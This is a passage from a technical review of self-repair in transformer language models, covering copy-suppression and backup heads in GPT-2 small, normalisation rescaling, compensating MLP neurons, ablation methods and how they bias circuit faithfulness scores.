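This is a share of the net change, so any head that contributed less after the removal makes the other heads' shares larger. The comparison appears to cover only attention heads, although MLP layers supplied much of the compensation in the larger model that McGrath and colleagues studied. McDougall and colleagues say the experiment removed all three name movers, but the caption of their plot mentions only the two in layer 9. The difference matters for head 10.7 because it runs in parallel with name mover 10.0, so removing 10.0 can't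 change 10.7's output.

### Backup heads use the same signal in reverse

Most of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which also respond to the name movers, but in the opposite direction:

| | Negative heads (like N) | Backup heads (like B) |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers predict "Mary" | attend to "Mary" more | attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | lowers her score | raises her score |
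| When the name movers are gone | lower her score less | raise her score more |

McDougall and colleagues found the difference in attention in the heads' weights. Using 141 names, they combined each name mover's OV circuit with a later head's QK circuit to see where the later head would attend after the name mover copied a given name. The copied name ranked near the top of the 141 for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

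So the name movers normally steer the backup heads away from "Mary", and removing the name movers stops this. This mechanism is more specific than a switch that turns on when something breaks, but it leaves open which part of the name movers' output has the effect. The backup heads must respond to some part other than the "Mary" direction, which is the part that raises her score. When the researchers deleted that direction from the signal reaching the backup heads' queries, most of these heads hardly changed. Adding more of it made the negative heads attend to "Mary" more, as expected, but did not reliably make the backup heads attend to her less. Even for head 10.7, the "Mary" direction accounted for slightly less than half of the name movers' influence on where the head attends. The researchers could not say what the other part represents.

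Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's score, head 11.10 in the next layer has less to suppress, so it suppresses more when 10.7 is missing. Suppose we add a second counterweight to the toy network, after N, which writes minus one third of the combined output of A and N. It writes −0.67 when N is present and −1 when N is absent, so removing N raises the margin by 0.67 instead of 1. This compensation pushes the output away from "Mary", because self-repair restores the removed component's effect whether or not that effect helped the right answer.

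### Why would training produce a head that opposes the prediction?

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations and call them speculative. One is calibration, which means matching the model's confidence to how often it is right. Language models learn by reducing the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the word that came next, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives a word 98%, raising that to 99.5% reduces the loss by 0.015 when the word is right. When the word is wrong and there is only one alternative, the loss rises by 1.4. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 98.9% of the time.

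Head 10.7 behaves as this explanation predicts. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more concentrated and overconfident, but 10.7 spreads them out and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (The researchers also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and is probably a slip.) The head helps on average, but it makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better.

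Some neurons also reduce confidence, and they can do so without information about the text's content. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium, which write large vectors that point in almost no token's direction. These vectors enlarge the stream, so the normalisation step divides by a larger *σ* and all the logits shrink together. This lowers the loss only if the model was overconfident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) also describes token frequency neurons, which move the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of words, roughly the best guess a model could make without context.

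If a network can lower its confidence in all its predictions, calibration alone doesn't explain why head 10.7 acts so selectively on words that have already appeared. The second explanation accounts for this selectivity. A word that has occurred once in a text is more likely to occur again, so early heads may learn to copy such words crudely, and a later head could reduce the loss by correcting that copying. This would also explain why the head doesn't suppress "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance does little to predict whether they will come next. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the other two explanations fit this behavior too.

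Their third explanation is that a model that uses the same matrix to read and score tokens has a built-in tendency to predict the current token again, which a negative head could counter. This can't be the whole reason, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Those models were also trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't depend on it.

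#### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the copying explanation by checking when each kind of head forms. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran a similar test on Pythia models saved throughout training. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name for a period. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose "Mary" over the repeated "John" in only 32% of sentences, worse than guessing, although its general predictions were still improving.

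Two findings link this period to copying without suppression. First, the researchers found a set of heads that raise the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the margin by 0.18 to 0.80 points in all four models tested. When the researchers changed only the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved toward the new name, which shows that they were copying.

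Second, the head that most helps the finished model by lowering "John" was almost inactive at the low point. It gave 0.9% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, or 35% of the way to its final value. The same test moved the margin 68% of the way in the model with 410 million parameters and 41% in the model with 1 billion.

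We would expect this order if suppression forms in response to crude copying, but the experiment doesn't establish that copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might have produced the same order for other reasons, and that distinguishing these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training. Their heads also suppress the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 suppresses the right one. Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether their heads respond to the model's current prediction.

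### Suppressors in larger models

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues tested whether opposing heads correct false statements or just discourage copying. They used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". When they multiplied the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 paid to the false answer by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 5,274 times out of 10,000, up from 412. They were repeating experiments by Ortu and colleagues, who had called such heads factual recall heads.

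But when the prompt stated the true answer, strengthening the heads made the models less likely to repeat it. At ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B each gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also" instead. The heads evidently suppress copied answers, whether true or false. In GPT-2 small, many of the extra true answers in the first experiment may have been copied from the subject's name. With the heads strengthened, the model gave the true answer on 71% of prompts where it was part of that name, and on only 23% of the rest.

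Suppression was more specialised in Pythia-6.9B. Some heads strongly affected one category of answer and had almost no effect on others. Head 24.5 favoured the false answer for locations but the true answer for languages. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined heads that make a model's original answer less likely once the question contains a negation. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, resetting five heads to their outputs on the version without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. For head 31.13, resetting only what it had read from the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. The head therefore makes an answer less likely by reading it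 in the prompt, as head 10.7 does. However, negation triggers the effect, and the result doesn't show that the head responds to the current prediction.

Models a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small therefore also show this general kind of suppression, but there is less evidence for the exact three-step rule. In GPT-2 medium, the query-key test identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right name. In the Llama models, McDougall and colleagues continued to find heads whose output weights tend to reverse what they read, but no head in a larger model fitted the rule as closely as head 10.7. The 39% figure comes from a single task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model.

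## How common is self-repair on ordinary text, and what else produces it?

Self-repair is common on ordinary text, but it is usually partial, and the amount varies widely from token to token. The main evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Earlier experiments used narrow sets of prompts, such as sentences about Mary and John, or removed whole layers.

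Besides opposing heads and backup heads, the final normalisation step, small groups of MLP neurons and the softmax inside attention can each restore part of a lost effect.

### Removing one head at a time

In their main experiment, Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of the Pile, its training dataset. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated passage. The replacement usually contributes almost nothing to the correct next token's logit, so the direct effect of the ablation is close to the negative of the head's original contribution. Self-repair is again the total effect minus the direct effect, measured here on the correct token's logit relative to the vocabulary average.

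Averaged over all the text, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head had contributed. But most heads contribute much on only a few tokens, so this average mostly reflects tokens where there was little to restore. Rushing and Nanda therefore repeated the calculation on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many later-layer heads showed self-repair across model sizes and families, though the amount varied between heads in the same layer. The measure is less informative about early heads, which have little direct effect to restore.

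The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable drop. Rushing and Nanda think removing heads is therefore often good enough for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if compensation shrinks their measured effect. A component of moderate importance is easier to misclassify, especially if the network compensates more for its removal than for that of others.

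### Large differences between tokens

Self-repair varies a lot around these averages. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each head's contribution on 5,000 individual tokens against the change in the logit when the head was removed. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount differed greatly between tokens. The other two showed no clear relation between contribution and logit change. One of these, L20H14, made large contributions on some tokens, so later computation may offset nearly all of its effect.

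On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the removed head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose even though that head had been supporting it.

McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation when they removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda expected removing smaller parts to give cleaner results, but it didn't. Some of the variation may come from the replacement text, because the head's output on that unrelated passage also enters the residual stream and affects later components.

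This variation makes it hard to give an overall rate of self-repair, because a few extreme cases can dominate an average. For example, if a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and the logit rises by 0.19 when the head is removed, the repair is 0.20, or 2,000% of the head's contribution.

### Normalisation makes the remaining contributions larger

Removing a head often reduces the norm (length) of the final stream, so the model divides the stream by a smaller *σ*. If the norm falls from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by a ninth.

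The amount this restores depends on the size of what is left. The table shows a head that adds 3 points to the right token's logit and nothing to the wrong token's, so it adds 3 points to the margin.

| | Right token's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15 | 4 |
| Without the head, old *σ* | 12 | 1 |
| Without the head, new *σ* | 13.33 | 1.11 |
| Share of the loss restored | 44% | 4% |

Rescaling can also produce over-repair. If the head had contributed only 0.5 of the 15 points, the remaining 14.5 would grow to 16.1, which is more than the intact model's logit. The logit rises whenever removing the head shortens the stream by a larger percentage (here 10%) than the head contributed to the logit (here 3%).

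Removing a head's output can shorten or lengthen the stream, depending on the output's direction. Suppose the stream has a norm of 10 and the head's output has a norm of 1. Removing the output lowers the norm to 9 if it points the same way as the rest of the stream, lowers it to 9.95 if it is at right angles to the rest, and raises it to 11 if it points the opposite way. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly supports the right token, other components probably support it too, so their outputs partly align. We would therefore expect rescaling to matter most for the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects.

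They checked this on head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the head's top 2% of tokens, removing it reduced *σ* in 91% of cases when they used resample ablation, 99% when they replaced its output with an average, and 100% when they set its output to zero.

The Pythia models allow a cleaner test because their attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Any compensation for removing such a head must come from rescaling, and many last-layer heads in Pythia-1B did show self-repair. Setting one last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero shortened the residual stream by about 5%. With that much rescaling, a logit of 15 rises unless the head had contributed more than 0.75 points. Rushing and Nanda regard a direct effect above 1 as significant in many models, so a 5% change is large enough to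 hide or reverse the apparent effect of many heads.

#### What the figure of 30% means

To estimate how much normalisation contributes, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. On the top 2% of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30% of the removed head's direct effect in many layers of most models.

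The figure is a share of the head's contribution, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If all mechanisms together restored 60% of a head's contribution and normalisation alone restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also set every value below 0% to 0% and every value above 100% to 100% before averaging, because the raw percentages were so extreme. This clipping alone can produce a positive average. For example, values of 300%, −200%, 20% and −120% on four tokens average zero, but clipping changes them to 100%, 0%, 20% and 0%, which average 30%. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. The last-layer heads are better evidence that normalisation can cause self-repair, since nothing else could have compensated for them.

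### Neurons that stop cancelling a head's output

Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late MLP layers that behave like N in the toy network. They call it erasure when these neurons cancel a head's output, and anti-erasure when the cancelling stops because the head is gone.

McGrath and colleagues had already seen whole MLP layers respond in this way. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda removed head L10H11 from Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they picked the neuron in that layer that compensated most. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the head was removed. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total output would have hidden their opposition. However, picking the neuron with the largest upward change favours neurons that started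 low, so the selection probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat.

A few neurons can produce much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed head L30H8 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron restored 10% of the head's direct effect.

Across the rest of the layer, in the four models examined, about 60% of the neurons barely changed, while the other 40% shifted by small amounts that largely cancelled out. These shifts make a neuron's share of the repair hard to interpret. If three neurons restore 0.4 points and hundreds of others remove 0.3, the layer restores 0.1 points, and the three neurons account for 400% of it. In Llama-7B, only the neuron that compensated most had typically been opposing the right token, so neurons ceasing to oppose that token can't explain all the compensation in that model.

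Which neurons compensate also depends on the text. When the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M compensated for L10H11, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small can suppress almost any copied word, but the compensating neurons seem to oppose narrower sets of predictions. Rushing and Nanda suggest that they may be related to suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens.

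### Attention shifts to another copy of the information

The softmax inside an attention head can hide the importance of the components that determine where the head attends. Because attention weights add up to 1, removing one position's score shifts its weight to the other positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the head's output barely changes if those positions hold similar information. For instance, if a text mentions Mary twice, a head that copies her name could take it from either mention.

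In their example, three positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0, and the head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first score moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score doesn't change the output either. But if we remove both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

The restoration is partial if the values are similar but not identical. With values of 1, 0.8 and 0, the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.8 when we remove the first score. Without the redistribution, it would fall to 0.4.

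Methods that estimate importance from derivatives have the same problem. If *a*ⱼ is the score of position *j*, *s*ⱼ its weight, and *g*ⱼ the rate at which the model's output *y* rises with that weight, then:

∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σₖ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

The derivative depends on how position *j* differs from the other positions the head attends to. In the example, the first two positions have the same *g* and the third has no weight, so the derivative is zero for both positions that have weight.

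Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks such as answering questions and checking facts. They took the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of *g*. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They set the thresholds only to get a countable sample, so the counts don't show how much of a component's effect this mechanism typically restores.

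Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output after its softmax had run, so redistribution inside the removed head can't explain their results. Redistribution in later heads could contribute if the removal changed those heads' attention scores.

Edin and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on whether softmax or normalisation matters more. Their method for scoring the importance of input words corrects for each effect separately, and they tested it by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the model's output changed. In Llama-3.2 1B, leaving out the softmax correction lowered the test score by 0.01 to 0.04 across six datasets, while leaving out the normalisation correction lowered it by 0.07 to 0.34. In Qwen-2.5 3B, leaving out the normalisation correction never lowered the test score, but leaving out the softmax correction lowered it on five of the six datasets. The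 balance therefore seems to depend on the model, though this test measures the quality of the importance scores rather than self-repair.

### Models without normalisation

If *σ* were constant, rescaling could not compensate for anything. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made *σ* constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced it with a fixed average at one normalisation step after another, training the model further between replacements. On filtered text from the Pile, the resulting models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of only 0.009 on web text for a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, though from a single training run. Since models can work nearly as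 well without normalisation, any repair it provides can't be essential to their performance.

Baroni and colleagues also measured how much rescaling matters for individual heads. They calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit twice, once with *σ* held constant and once with *σ* recomputed after subtracting the head's output. In the original GPT-2 small, the two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the direct effect, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 66%. In the version without normalisation, they were identical because *σ* can't change.

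The 49% figure supports Rushing and Nanda's claim that rescaling is large relative to what a single head contributes. But it does not account for direction, so cases where rescaling increased the loss count as much as cases where it partly reversed it. Subtracting a head's whole output also sets that output to zero, which in Rushing and Nanda's experiments tended to reduce the residual stream's norm the most.

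A more direct test would be to remove heads from the models without normalisation and let later components respond. Any compensation for a head's direct effect would then have to come from later heads and MLP layers. Baroni and colleagues' main experiments didn't include this test. Its results might not carry over to the original models, because the extra training changed other behaviour. The version of GPT-2 medium without normalisation makes more confident predictions than the original, and its entropy neurons, which act in the original by enlarging *σ*, no longer affect the loss.

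Removing normalisation also failed to make derivative-based estimates of patching effects more accurate on Mary-and-John sentences. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. Edin and colleagues' result makes the softmax an obvious candidate.

### Why the share differs between studies

Two studies from 2026 found a smaller role for normalisation. When Gong and colleagues froze *σ* on Mary-and-John sentences, the backup heads kept most of their gain in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. These results are compatible with the 30% figure because Rushing and Nanda compared the rescaling of a whole logit with one head's contribution, while the later studies measured how much of the growth in other components' effects came from rescaling. If *σ* falls by a tenth, a logit of 15 gains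 1.67 points, but a single component's contribution of 1 gains only 0.11.

The type of intervention also matters. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation on a true statement with its activation on a matching false one, or the reverse. Deleting an activation typically lowers the stream's norm, but replacing it need not, because the replacement still adds a vector to the stream. When they pushed the activation further in the same direction, the norm sometimes rose, and normalisation then weakened the remaining contributions.

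The task probably also matters. GPT-2 small has several heads that can copy "Mary" when the usual ones are missing, and their response can outweigh the effect of rescaling. On a random passage from the Pile, a removed head may have no such backup, so rescaling would make up a larger share of any compensation.

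## Does the way a component is removed provoke the compensation?

The removal method affects how much compensation occurs, but some occurs whether researchers replace a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can compensate. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

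### Four ways to remove a component

Let *A*(*x*) be a component's output on input *x*, let *X*′ be another input drawn at random from the same collection, and let E stand for an average over inputs.

| Ablation | *A*(*x*) becomes | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing |
| Mean | E[*A*(*X*′)] | the component's average output |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′) | its output on another input |
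| Optimal | *a*ₒₚₜ | the constant that does the least damage |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. If *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction and *M*(*x*; *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, then

*a*ₒₚₜ = the *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*; *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *L* measures how far apart two predictions are. Li and Janson use KL divergence and find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

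Suppose a component writes 5 on one input and 7 on another, and a later component subtracts 6 from that value and adds the result to the margin. In the intact network, the later component adds −1 on the first input and +1 on the second.

| Ablation | Component writes | Added on first input | Added on second input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, then 7 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −6 | 37 |
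| Mean | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample (from the other input) | 7, then 5 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| Optimal | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the difference between 5 and 7 carries information about the input. Replacing the output with its mean removes that information but keeps the constant 6 that the later component relies on. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant, so the later component adds −6, which it never does in the intact network. Resampling the output keeps its typical size but supplies the wrong information.

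The mean and the optimal constant are equal here because the later component is linear and we measured squared error. If the later component wrote 0 for any reading below 6, the intact outputs would be 0 and 1. The best constant would then be 6.5, which gives 0.5 on both inputs, while the mean would give 0 on both. Li and Janson point out that real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

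### The off-distribution objection

Critics of ablation can argue as follows:

1. An ablation puts the network into an internal state that it never met in training.
2. Later components respond to such states unpredictably.
3. The repair or damage that researchers measure may therefore be an artefact of the experiment.

The first premise is true of nearly every ablation. It can be true even of resampling, which replaces a component's output with a value the component really produces on some input, because values that are natural one by one can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which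 is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough such swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

In the Mary-and-John sentence, a resampled name mover may write "Anna" into a stream in which everything else indicates "Mary", a combination that ordinary sentences may never produce. Li and Janson add that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing nearly any neuron alone creates a state that the network would never reach by itself.

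An unnatural state is harmless if later computation ignores the unnatural part, as when an intervention adds a vector in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero. Grant and colleagues contrast this with hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but active after an intervention. They built a small network in which three hidden units decide between two classes, and the third unit is inactive on every natural input. Shifting the inputs of one class by the average difference between the classes changed the network's decision, as intended. But for one of the two inputs they shifted, the whole change came through the third unit, so a researcher who looked only at the decision would have credited the wrong mechanism.

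If a backup head contributes only after an ablation, perhaps the unnatural state activated it, and it would never take over in normal use. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small don't fit this description well, because as a group they already contribute to the intact model's score. Their larger contribution after the name movers are ablated could still be partly an artefact.

#### What noise does to the name movers

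The best-documented case of a disrupted mechanism comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another ordinary sentence with the opposite answer, or added large random noise to the token's vector.

On intact sentences, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 58%. After the replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles swapped. After the noise, their attention was 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John", so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' normal outputs recovered the whole margin after the replacement but only about half of it after the noise. The noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps the model on intact sentences.

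Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They extend the concern to any intervention that gives the network unfamiliar internal inputs, including ablation. But they add noise to the input, where it affects every later layer, and replacing one late head's output with its average disturbs the network much less. Their result supports the second premise for noise, but it doesn't establish how far the premise holds for the ablations in most self-repair studies.

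Grant and colleagues also measured how far three interventions, all different from ordinary head ablation, moved a model's states. One of them shifts a state by an average difference, as in their small network. All three moved the states further from the natural ones than the natural ones are from each other. They caution that this doesn't mean that studies using these methods reached wrong conclusions.

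### How much of the damage is misinformation?

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm done by the value that replaces the component's output, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or can conflict with the information other components carry.

For example, suppose a model relies on a single component to pick one of two labels with certainty. If we could delete that component's information cleanly, the best remaining answer would be 50% for each label, with a loss of 0.69. If we instead replace the component's output with its output on an input that has the other label, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

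They measured the size of the second part on the Mary-and-John task by ablating every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This method works only where researchers can write suitable pairs of sentences.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
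|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. All three methods substitute a constant, which carries no information about the input, so lost information can't explain the extra damage from zero and mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of that extra damage to spoofing.

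This supports the third premise for damage, but it is a weaker case against repair. Spoofing, where a misleading replacement disrupts later components, usually increases the total loss and so reduces the measured compensation, which would hide self-repair. Rescaling after zero ablation can instead make repair look larger, so the overall bias depends on the method and the component.

Optimal ablation doesn't show how much repair occurs either. It selects the constant that lets the rest of the network perform best, which may also be the one that draws the most help from backups. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring in mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is less convincing for the task they tested, because the model has backup heads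 for it. They also measured only the total damage, so a component with a low score may have contributed little or had good substitutes.

Another way to avoid spoofing is to train the network with dropout, so that it learns to process an output of zero as a missing component. But dropout also trains the network to spread work over many components. As Li and Janson point out, the measurement would then be more accurate, but for a network that training had made more redundant.

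### Faithfulness scores change with the method

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it, so the score depends on how they ablate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to cut whole components, single connections or complete paths
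- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to alter
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a damaged one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit came from averaging the outputs of whole heads and leaving each circuit head intact only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the same circuit. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Altering every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim used individual connections at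 specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score even depends on whether we average the margins before calculating the percentage or calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the first method says the circuit recovers 100%. The second method gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

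The replacement also affects which circuit looks best. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's automated search found circuits with fewer connections and about 85% lower loss than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

Some of these disagreements arise because different ways of removing a component measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One connection in it supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection appears unnecessary. Three automated search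 methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling (or an approximation to it), while the reference circuit they were scored against was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation method and searched over connections, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

For the Mary-and-John task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if the question is only which name it will be.

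### What survives a change of method

The finding that compensation exists holds up best across removal methods. Erramilli found it in GPT-2 small both when replacing a component's output with its average and when replacing it with zeros. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found it in other models using resampled outputs. Ahmad and colleagues describe each conventional ablation as an uncontrolled dose of the same intervention. They saw later components respond even when they kept the altered neuron within its natural range of activation, and the same components also responded to an unrelated kind of disturbance.

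Copy suppression gives independent support, because McDougall and colleagues could read much of head 10.7's behaviour from its weights without removing anything.

The exact amount of compensation is less robust. Two experiments on GPT-2 small's three name movers gave conflicting results on whether removing them lowers the margin at all, although both used averages as replacements. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction between a head and the rest of the network grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's normal output and its replacement. A compensation figure of 60% or a ranking of components therefore means little without a description of the replacement.

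A study of self-repair should therefore report at least the following:

- **The replacement.** This includes the texts that supplied it, the number of samples, the token positions, and whether the researchers cut components or connections.
- **A second method.** Where matched sentences exist, resampling from them is a good first choice, with mean ablation as the check. If only zero ablation produces the repair, rescaling or a missing constant is a likely cause.
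- **Direct and total effects under each method,** with the normalisation factor both frozen and free.
- **The spread across inputs,** along with the order in which the researchers averaged.
- **The scale of the output.** Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin over probability, which can conceal opposing heads. When they patched normal outputs into altered sentences, "Mary" began with a probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 points, and their test missed one of the two negative heads.
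- **The distance from natural states.** Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that later layers don't ignore and repeating the intervention in other contexts. They have no general test for which divergences are harmful, but checking whether the compensating components are ever active on unaltered text would at least expose a hidden pathway like the one in their small network.

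## Is self-repair learned error correction or a side effect?

There are two main explanations for why later components compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. On the correction view, training rewarded components that respond to errors in earlier computation and reduce them. On the passive view, later components compute the same function as before, and the output partly recovers because the removal changed their input.

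In both views, training produced the weights of every backup head and counterweight. The views differ on whether training favoured those weights because they repair damage. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the loss on ordinary text by suppressing copied words. If training favoured the head for that reason, its part in self-repair is a side effect.

Ordinary training gives little direct reward for repairing a missing head, because the model never processes text with a head missing unless the developers use dropout or something similar. But a head may also fail without being removed. If a name mover attends to the wrong name in an unusual sentence, training would reward another head for compensating.

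If training selected for repair, compensation should move the output toward the right answer and be stronger in models that trained with parts missing. If compensation is passive, researchers should be able to predict it from how later components behave in the intact network, and it should occur even where it does harm. One result from GPT-2 small fits the passive view better, because removing head 10.7 makes head 11.10 suppress more, which pushes the output away from the right name.

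### Changing a signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues make the most detailed case for the passive view. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. They kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. They defined the margin as the average logit of the right verdict's word forms minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's word forms.

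In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for more than half of the verdict. Giving these neurons their activations from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin. The researchers call them the core. If a core neuron's activation is *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, they set it to

*m* + (*λ*/2)(*a* − *a*′), where *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2

The number *λ* is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, −1 sets it to its activation on the partner statement, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model was given. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 and 2. In this example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which takes the activation past its value on the false statement.

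They then measured how 81 later directions responded. A direction here is a neuron, a single attention channel or a fixed combination of either, and they chose directions whose weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong". Its contribution is the margin lost when it takes its activation from the partner statement, with the partner's core moved by a matching dose. They described the response with a straight line:

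contribution = own + slope × *λ*

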